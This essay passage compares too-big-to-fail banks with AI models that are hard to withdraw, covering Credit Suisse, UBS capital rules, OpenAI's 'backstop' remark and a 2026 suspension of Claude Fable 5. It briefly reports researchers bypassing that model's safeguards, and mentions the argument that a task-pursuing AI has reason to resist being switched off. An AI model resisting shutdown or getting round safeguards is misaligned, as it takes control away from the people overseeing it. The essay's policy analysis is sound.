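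About 3,600 investors challenged the write-off in Switzerland. In October 2025 the Federal Administrative Court overturned it in a partial ruling, finding that Credit Suisse had still met its capital requirements and that the contractual conditions for a write-off had not been fulfilled. According to SRF's *Credit-Suisse-Notübernahme*, FINMA and UBS appealed to the Federal Supreme Court, and the lower court suspended its remaining cases until the appeal is decided. The appeal was still pending in autumn 2026. *UBS and the legal labyrinth of Credit Suisse’s AT1 debt* (Clancy and Wilkes, 2025) reports that the ruling could leave UBS liable for billions or for nothing.

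Investors have had less success in the United States. In July 2026 a federal appeals court in New York rejected a claim for about $370 million, because Switzerland had acted as a regulator and was immune from the suit. Some investors, including a Japanese group that filed a claim in late 2025, are also pursuing arbitration under investment treaties.

In a separate case, the Federal Supreme Court ruled in September 2026 that the government could cancel or reduce the bonuses of Credit Suisse's managers because of the public support, even though UBS had since ended that support.

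### Whether the rules failed

Bautzer (2026), in *How to ensure the next Credit Suisse fails 'well'*, reports that regulators plan to change resolution rules after criticism that they ignored living wills in earlier collapses. The strongest evidence for this criticism is that when Credit Suisse failed, the state helped ensure that holders of its bail-in bonds were repaid in full. Investors had bought more than 50 billion francs of these bonds, which were designed to absorb losses in a failure.

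The FSB takes a more favourable view. It argues that the rules worked because they gave Swiss officials a plan they could have carried out, and that choosing another option does not show that the plan was unworkable. Officials dealing with Citigroup in 2008 had no such plan. Having one probably also strengthened the Swiss authorities' position in the negotiations. Credit Suisse's board accepted 3 billion francs, less than half the bank's market value two days earlier, and its shareholders would have got nothing if the talks had failed.

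However, the FSB helped to write the rules it was judging, and nobody can know whether an unused plan would have worked. The preparation clearly gave officials more choice than their predecessors had in 2008, but it did much less to solve the commitment problem. FINMA says that resolution should be a last resort, used only when no other measure would stabilize the bank equally well. A lender who believes FINMA can expect to be repaid whenever a willing buyer exists and the state is prepared to help.

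The support cost Swiss taxpayers nothing in the end. Credit Suisse repaid its emergency loans, and UBS gave up the guarantee in August 2023 without using it. But the state had carried the risk for almost five months. If the guaranteed assets had lost 8 billion francs, UBS would have paid the first 5 billion and taxpayers the other 3 billion.

Officials' willingness to use resolution also affects how much capital banks need. According to the Ramsden speech, British regulators assume that a credible resolution system makes crises rarer and cheaper, so they set their benchmark for bank capital about 5 percentage points lower than they otherwise would. If officials would avoid resolution in a real crisis, that reduction is too large.

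### A larger UBS and the argument over its capital

The merger left Switzerland with one giant bank, whose balance sheet is about twice the size of the country's economy, according to Business Day's *Switzerland softens proposed UBS capital rules but keeps key demand* (2026). The government has since focused on how UBS's Swiss parent bank funds its foreign subsidiaries. The parent must currently hold capital equal to 60 percent of their value, and a quarter of that capital can be AT1 bonds.

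Suppose a subsidiary is worth 100 on the parent's books and the parent holds 60 of capital against it. In a crisis, the parent can sell it for only 30 and loses 70. The loss uses up the 60 and another 10 that was supporting the parent's other business, so the sale weakens the parent just when it needs help. With capital of 90, the parent could absorb the loss and have 20 left. The parliamentary inquiry criticized FINMA for a 2017 concession that made Credit Suisse's parent bank look better capitalized than it was, partly through how it valued its subsidiaries.

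In June 2025 the government proposed raising the requirement to 100 percent, in a package that would have increased UBS's capital needs by up to $26 billion. UBS called the plan an "extreme overreaction", according to Bloomberg's *UBS Faces $26 Billion Capital Demand From Swiss Bank Reforms*. The bill that followed in April 2026 kept the 100 percent but softened other parts of the package, reducing the estimated increase to about $20 billion. According to Mondaq's *Too-big-to-fail Reforms* (2026), the bill would phase in the requirement over seven years, starting at 65 percent.

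UBS argues that the requirement would put it at a disadvantage to foreign rivals, and preferred an alternative that relied more on AT1 bonds. The government thinks those bonds absorb losses less reliably, and the unfinished lawsuits support that concern. The Swiss National Bank has said that UBS already has enough capital to meet the government's demand and could keep paying its shareholders during the transition, according to Bloomberg's *UBS Has Enough Capital to Meet Government Demands, SNB Says*. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether UBS keeps profits in its Swiss parent bank or distributes them.

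In September 2026 the upper house of the Swiss parliament voted 29 to 16 for a requirement of 90 percent, which UBS says would mean about $16 billion of extra capital (Bloomberg, *UBS Vows to Keep Fighting Swiss Capital Push After Vote Defeat*). A lower-house committee backed the same figure in November by 13 votes to 12 (Realtid, *Bakslag för UBS*). The committee also asked the government to review how UBS values its subsidiaries, which could reduce the amount. The full lower house is due to vote on December 16, and UBS plans to present its strategic options, including a possible move abroad, in early February (*UBS Aktie*, 2026). Any changes by the lower house would send the bill back to the upper house, and the Social Democrats have suggested they could seek a referendum against a weaker version (Reuters, *Swiss parliamentary committee backs 90% capital plan for UBS*, 2026).

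A second set of proposals, published in August 2026, responds to Credit Suisse's shortage of cash. Large banks would have to keep a minimum amount of collateral ready for emergency loans, and FINMA could intervene earlier and impose fines. Observer's *UBS CEO Sergio Ermotti Wants Limits on Swiss Regulators’ Power to Intervene* (2026) reports that UBS supports preparing collateral but opposes larger liquidity reserves and wants clearer limits on when FINMA can act.

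UBS's opposition to extra capital is weaker evidence of wanting to be hard to close than Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's campaign against receivership. Extra capital is expensive whether or not a bank wants protection, and UBS says it has spent more than $1.5 billion making its legal structure easier to wind down. Its attempt to limit early intervention is stronger evidence, although a bank could also want clear rules because it fears arbitrary decisions.

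In September 2025, FINMA (2025) considered a bail-in of UBS feasible but did not yet consider the bank's emergency plan executable. By November 2026, UBS had integrated that plan into its group-wide planning, and FINMA approved its recovery plan for the first time since the merger. A bail-in would still need a large public source of emergency cash, according to Portfolio's *Nem kegyelmeztek a képviselők a legnagyobb svájci banknak* (2026). UBS has also worked on alternatives, including a sale of the entire bank.

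Officials relied on a sale to UBS in 2023, but they may have no similar option if UBS itself fails. No other Swiss bank is large enough to buy it, and a foreign G-SIB that took it over would become even harder to close. The FSB warned in 2023 that selling failed banks to stronger ones could make the too-big-to-fail problem worse, and that a failing G-SIB might find no larger buyer. *Big banks could be sidelined from future rescue deals* (Clancy, 2025) reports the FSB's concern that the biggest banks may already be too large to take on another bank's assets.

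## How far the comparison with AI holds

Swiss officials could set aside their plan for Credit Suisse because UBS was there to take over its clients. The users of an AI system might also have somewhere to go, depending on whether they lose the developer, the model (the trained program) or the service itself. Suppose a hospital pays a developer to run a model that summarizes patients' records. If the developer goes bankrupt, another firm may buy the model and keep it running. If the model proves dangerous, the developer may be able to move the hospital to a different one. The hospital loses the service itself only if neither another model nor its own staff can do the work.

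Someone who calls AI too big to fail could mean the company, the service or the model, and a reason to protect one is not always a reason to protect the others. When Washington Mutual failed in 2008, for example, its customers kept their branches and accounts while its owners lost heavily.

### The argument from dependence

Officials at Britain's foreign ministry once asked Sourbut, a writer on AI risk, whether people could just unplug an AI that became too dangerous. Sourbut's *Can't we just unplug it?* lists six properties that would make this difficult. For example, a system might become powerful too fast for anyone to react, or run in so many places that nobody could find them all. The property most like a large bank's is that other valuable things depend on the system. Removing it would damage them, which makes switching it off less attractive and gives the particular people harmed a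 reason to resist. Sourbut therefore asks who the "we" doing the unplugging would be. A safety regulator might want a model gone while the hospitals and companies that use it want to keep it.

Sourbut expects this kind of damage to be the first serious obstacle to switching off AI systems, and thinks emotional dependence may matter as much as economic dependence. People who regard a chatbot as a friend or partner, or who worry about its welfare, might oppose its removal even if they could easily do without its help. Banks have no real equivalent, since most depositors only want their money to be safe and available. The argument does not depend on an AI wanting anything, but it does rest on analogies, and Sourbut accepts that it is hard to predict how far people will come to depend on AI.

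In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) worry that many organizations depend on the same few suppliers. They cite an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88 percent of businesses' use of large language models through programming interfaces in 2025. Thousands of companies that use the same model can all make the same mistake at once, whereas people who decide separately make different mistakes. Chin and colleagues point to the rules for G-SIBs and suggest that society might give AI companies duties that increase with their systemic importance. They suggest this in a single passage and do not work out how to measure that importance or what the duties would be.

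A score like the one used for banks could count an AI model's users, the other products that rely on it, and the time its customers would need to replace it. Replacement time probably deserves the most weight. A model with a million users who could switch in an afternoon would be easier to remove than one used by fifty hospitals that would need a year. The capital surcharge is harder to adapt, because a developer's capital would not help a hospital that had lost its model. It might be more useful to require developers to give customers notice, help them move their data and keep an older model ready.

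The European Union's AI Act uses the phrase "systemic risk" in a different sense. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) explains that under the Act the risk must come from a model's "high-impact capabilities", which are those of the most advanced models. A powerful new model could qualify before anyone depended on it, while an older, weaker model might not qualify even if it ran the payrolls of thousands of companies. This test is a sensible way to find models that could do unusual harm, but it will not reliably find those that would be costly to remove.

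The comparison with banks looks different for a company and for a model:

| | Large bank | AI company | AI model in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to others if it goes | Unpaid creditors, forced sales, runs on similar banks, frozen payments | Losses for lenders and business partners, falling share prices, interrupted services | Interrupted work for users who have no substitute |
| The authority's commitment problem | It promises no rescue, then finds a rescue cheaper than a failure | The same, if the company's collapse would hurt enough others | It promises to remove unsafe models, then finds that removal hurts users at once |
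| Who gains from expected protection | Shareholders, managers and uninsured creditors | Shareholders, managers, lenders and business partners | The developer, which keeps its sales, and users who saved the cost of a fallback |
| Evidence of seeking it | Suggestive for bank mergers, stronger for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | A retracted remark about a government "backstop" | None in the history of banking |
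| Tools for removal | Receivership, bail-in, sale, living wills | Bankruptcy or sale | An order to withdraw it, a switch to another model, a return to manual work |

### Removing something that still works

A bank gains from expected protection mainly through cheaper debt, but a model has no lenders. Protection would keep the model in operation, and the financial gain would go to its developer. Researchers would have to study regulators' decisions to find out whether a model had such protection. One sign would be regulators giving a widely used model three months to fix a fault after withdrawing a little-used model overnight for the same fault.

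Officials usually close a bank because it cannot pay its debts or is about to run out of cash. A model may need removing even when its users are happy with it, for instance because criminals can also use it to break into computers. It may also need removing because it only seems to work. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) gives the example of a lender that uses a model to assess loan applications and begins to serve a new group of customers. The model still processes every application on time, but its assessments become less accurate. This failure would be harder to notice than a bank run because the lender's usual checks would show nothing wrong.

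This changes the commitment problem. Suppose a regulator promises to withdraw any model that has a 20 percent chance of causing an accident that would cost the country 100. The promise gives developers a reason to be careful. Then a popular model turns out to be that risky, and withdrawing it would cost its users 30. The expected cost of leaving it in use is only 20, so the regulator breaks the promise. Developers can foresee this, so they have less reason to be careful. If users had a fallback that cut the cost of withdrawal to 10, the regulator would do better to keep its promise, though the Credit Suisse case suggests it still might not.

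If officials cannot decide what to do, a bank in the middle of a run closes within days, while a model stays in use. Officials who withdraw a model cause visible disruption and may never be able to prove that they prevented an accident. However, a suspension is easier to reverse than a bank closure. A developer can switch a model back on once officials are satisfied, but a bank that has closed has usually lost its customers' trust for good.

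Money is less useful in an AI emergency than in a bank failure. A government can fully compensate a bank's depositors by paying them, but a hospital that has lost its model needs another way to process its records that day.

The evidence from mergers and lobbying that banks sought protection is about how people behaved. AI companies also have managers, shareholders and lobbyists, and could seek protection in the same way. Sourbut notes that developers have a clear incentive to encourage dependence while they compete for customers.

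None of this shows that an AI would plan to make itself hard to remove. A separate argument is that a system pursuing a task has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, because it will often do better at the task if they can't. Sourbut mentions this argument but treats it as a different question, because people can come to depend on a system whatever its aims. Testing the argument requires studying how AI systems behave, since the history of banking has no bearing on it.

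### OpenAI and the government "backstop"

On November 5, 2025, Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, suggested at a Wall Street Journal event that the US government could "backstop" the company's investments in AI infrastructure. According to KION, she said a guarantee could "really drop the cost of the financing" and let a company borrow more against what it was buying. The expansion she wanted to finance would cost more than $1 trillion, according to AFP's *After criticism, OpenAI retracts government guarantee idea* (2025).

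Suppose lenders will lend a company $6 billion towards a $10 billion data centre at 9 percent interest. If the government guaranteed the debt, they might lend $8 billion at 6 percent. The company would borrow a third more and still pay less interest, $480 million a year instead of $540 million. Friar was describing a funding advantage like the one large banks have, except that it would have come from an explicit guarantee.

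She withdrew the suggestion that night. "I used the word 'backstop' and it muddied the point," she wrote, according to Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*. The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company did not have or want government guarantees for its data centres. He added that taxpayers should not bail out companies that make bad decisions, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025). David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout and said that if one leading AI company failed, others would take its place, according to Storyboard18.

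Senator Elizabeth Warren was not reassured, and wrote to OpenAI that she feared it was laying the groundwork for government guarantees. She cited a letter the company had sent to the White House in October.

Leicht, in *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*, argues that OpenAI has more to gain from seeming too big to fail than from an actual bailout, which might come too late to restore public trust. The impression reassures investors and business partners, and it gives officials a reason to keep supporting AI companies, because nobody wants to preside over a stock market crash. OpenAI strengthens this impression by signing deals with companies and foreign governments, which then have their own reasons to want it to survive. In Leicht's view, the strategy works best if nobody talks about it openly, so Friar's remark was a setback. It led the White House to rule out a bailout and made critics suspicious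 of unrelated proposals, such as wider tax credits for the AI supply chain.

Leicht doubts that a bailout was ever likely. American carmakers got one in 2008 and 2009 because they employed many voters in a politically important state, while OpenAI employs comparatively few people, mostly in California. Other firms could find a use for its data centres and staff. AI is also unpopular, and a crash would make it harder to argue that the technology was valuable enough to rescue.

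Sacks's claim that rivals would replace a failed AI company is less certain. Leicht finds it difficult to see how OpenAI could fail without bringing down much of the industry, since its partners would lose their deals and investors would lose confidence in similar companies. Bank failures spread in much the same way. Lenders may also expect government support despite the White House's denial. Fannie Mae stated in its prospectuses that the government did not back its debt, but lenders still charged it less interest. An event study of AI companies' debt prices around Friar's remark and Sacks's reply would be a better guide to lenders' expectations than the denial.

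Friar's remark is more direct evidence of motive than anything in the data on bank mergers, because she was an executive explaining what a guarantee would be worth. But she was talking about cheap finance for data centres. A company could want that and still accept a regulator's right to withdraw one of its models.

### Whether a public stake would slow a removal

In June 2026 President Trump said he was looking at ways to give the public a stake in leading AI companies. The Financial Times then reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5 percent of its shares and had suggested that other leading developers do the same (Reuters, in Khaleej Times, *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake, FT reports*, 2026). Reuters could not immediately verify the report. The shares would go into a fund like Alaska's, which invests oil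 revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure* (Avcioglu, 2026) values the stake at about $42.6 billion, based on OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion.

Governments took much larger stakes in failing banks than OpenAI was offering, but they did so to rescue the banks. OpenAI was offering shares while it was still growing, so a government stake would not be a bailout. It could, however, affect how officials treat the company. In *US government could take a stake in OpenAI*, Thubron reports critics' concern that the government would be both shareholder and regulator.

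The direct financial conflict would be small. If withdrawing a model cut OpenAI's value by 10 percent, the government's stake would lose about $4.3 billion, or roughly $13 for each American. If the fund also held shares in rival developers, it would recover some of that loss as customers moved to them. Slowing down the whole industry would bring no such offsetting gain, so a stake gives officials more reason to hesitate over a general rule than over withdrawing a single model.

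The political conflict could be larger. Voters who receive a yearly dividend from AI companies may object to anything that reduces it, and they would far outnumber the companies' employees. A passive stake, like the nearly 10 percent of Intel that the US government took in 2025 without board seats, would help a little, but politicians would still know that removing an AI system could shrink the dividend.

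Events in 2026 provide only weak evidence. In late June, OpenAI delayed the full public launch of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Altman had been discussing a public stake with officials since the previous year, so the prospect of owning shares evidently did not stop the government from asking. But the government did not yet own any shares, and delaying a launch disrupts fewer people than withdrawing a model already in use.

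### Preparing to do without a model

A living will starts with a list of the services that others could not do without. British financial firms already must make a similar list for their own operations, decide how much disruption each service could tolerate, and show that they could stay within that limit. Shelby proposes extending this to AI. A firm would record every important service that relies on a model, including models inside software it has bought. It would then ask whether each service could switch to another model, could continue in a reduced or manual form, or would have to stop.

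A bank might depend heavily on a chatbot to answer customers' questions, for example, but its call centre could take over if the bank had kept enough staff. The same bank might use a model to monitor payments, and it may have no fallback if it has scrapped the rule-based software that used to do this. Shelby would have the bank maintain a set of the old rules or plan another way out. A bank should also add up everything it gets from one supplier, because several minor uses can amount to a serious dependence.

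Shelby argues that a plan for people to take over from a model works only if the firm still employs enough of them and they practise often enough to keep their skills. Chin and colleagues cite an experiment by Liu and colleagues in which participants worked on fraction problems with an AI assistant. After the researchers removed the assistant without warning, the participants solved 57 percent of the test problems, compared with 73 percent for people who had never had it.

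Chin and colleagues also describe how Klarna, a payments company, replaced much of its customer service with an AI assistant that it said did the work of 700 people. Service got worse in unusual cases, and the company began hiring again. Klarna could hire at its own pace, which would not be possible for a firm that lost a model overnight. Chin and colleagues recommend giving AI more responsibility in small, reversible steps and keeping a plan for working without it.

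Single point of entry replaces a banking group's parent company while its branches stay open. A firm can replace an AI model in a similar way if its programs send their requests through an intermediate layer, which lets the firm change the model without rewriting the rest of its software. Shelby considers this kind of design the most valuable contribution a firm's technical staff can make. But a different model may give different answers to the same request, so the firm has to test the replacement before it needs it.

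Plans that each look sound can fail when many are used at once. Suppose three AI suppliers each handle 30 units of work and have room for 3 more. If a regulator withdraws one supplier's models, its customers need 30 units, but the other two suppliers can offer only 6. Failing banks have the same trouble finding buyers in a general crisis.

Customers also have too little reason to prepare for losing a model. Each pays for its own fallback, but others share the benefit, because a regulator can act more freely when fewer users would suffer. A customer may also assume that no regulator will withdraw a model on which so many others depend, just as the banks in Farhi and Tirole's paper expect to be helped together. These are reasons to require fallbacks by law, much as regulators require large banks to issue loss-absorbing debt.

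Britain has a legal basis for overseeing suppliers that many financial firms share. Under a 2023 law, the Treasury can designate a company as a critical third party if its failure would threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England and the other financial regulators published rules for these companies in November 2024. In April 2025, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee named dependence on a few AI suppliers as a possible source of systemic risk. When Shelby wrote in July 2026, commentators expected the Treasury to designate major AI and cloud companies.

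Like the G-SIB list, the British regime selects companies by the harm their failure would do. It can also reveal a shared dependence that no single bank could see. But it covers only finance, so it would not include a supplier that mattered only to hospitals. It is also designed to keep services running, and a regulator would still need the legal power to withdraw a dangerous model.

### Eighteen days without Claude Fable 5

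The US government found such a power in export controls. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, together with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of partners working on cyber defence. Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify weaknesses in software. On June 12 the government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the order unprecedented. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company cut off everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

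Users lost two Anthropic models but could still use the company's others, which provided most of its service. *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back*, a customer notice from the software company Cosmic, refers to automated work that had moved to Claude Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model. The research firm Gartner advised companies not to rely on this kind of automatic switch. It told them to decide which tasks an approved alternative could handle, and to pause any for which lower quality or different model behavior would be unacceptable.

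The suspension probably caused little disruption. Forrester's *Total Recall* notes that most companies had not yet seriously built Fable 5 into their products. Anthropic said the model was deployed to hundreds of millions of people, but people hardly depend on a model they have had for three days. The suspension shows that a government was willing to withdraw a leading model and that users could manage without it when they had barely begun to rely on it. It is poor evidence of what would happen if a government withdrew a model that companies had used for two years, and Forrester warns that the next suspension may not come as early.

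Access returned in stages. On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organizations. According to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), on June 30 it lifted the controls it had imposed 18 days earlier. Fable 5 was back the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, describes the result as a fragile truce between the company and the administration.

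In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. According to the company, it blocks the technique Amazon found more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before. When it blocks a request to Fable 5, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead, so users keep the service.

When the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5, the company complied the same day but objected. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argues that a narrow flaw should not be grounds for recalling a product with so many users. This is close to a too-big-to-fail argument, because it treats the number of users as a reason not to recall the model. But the statement also supports giving the government legal power to block unsafe models through a transparent and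 fair process. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, by contrast, opposed a regulator with the power to close them when Congress considered creating one. A company's public statement is weaker evidence than its lobbying, though, and Anthropic's support may depend on the details of a law.

The suspension also showed a problem with relying on another model as a fallback. Anthropic tested older and rival models and reported that several, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same software weaknesses, and that all of them could produce the one demonstration of an attack in Amazon's report. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. If the result is right, a government that applied the same standard to every developer would have had to withdraw Opus 4.8 as well, and users would have lost their fallback along with Fable 5.
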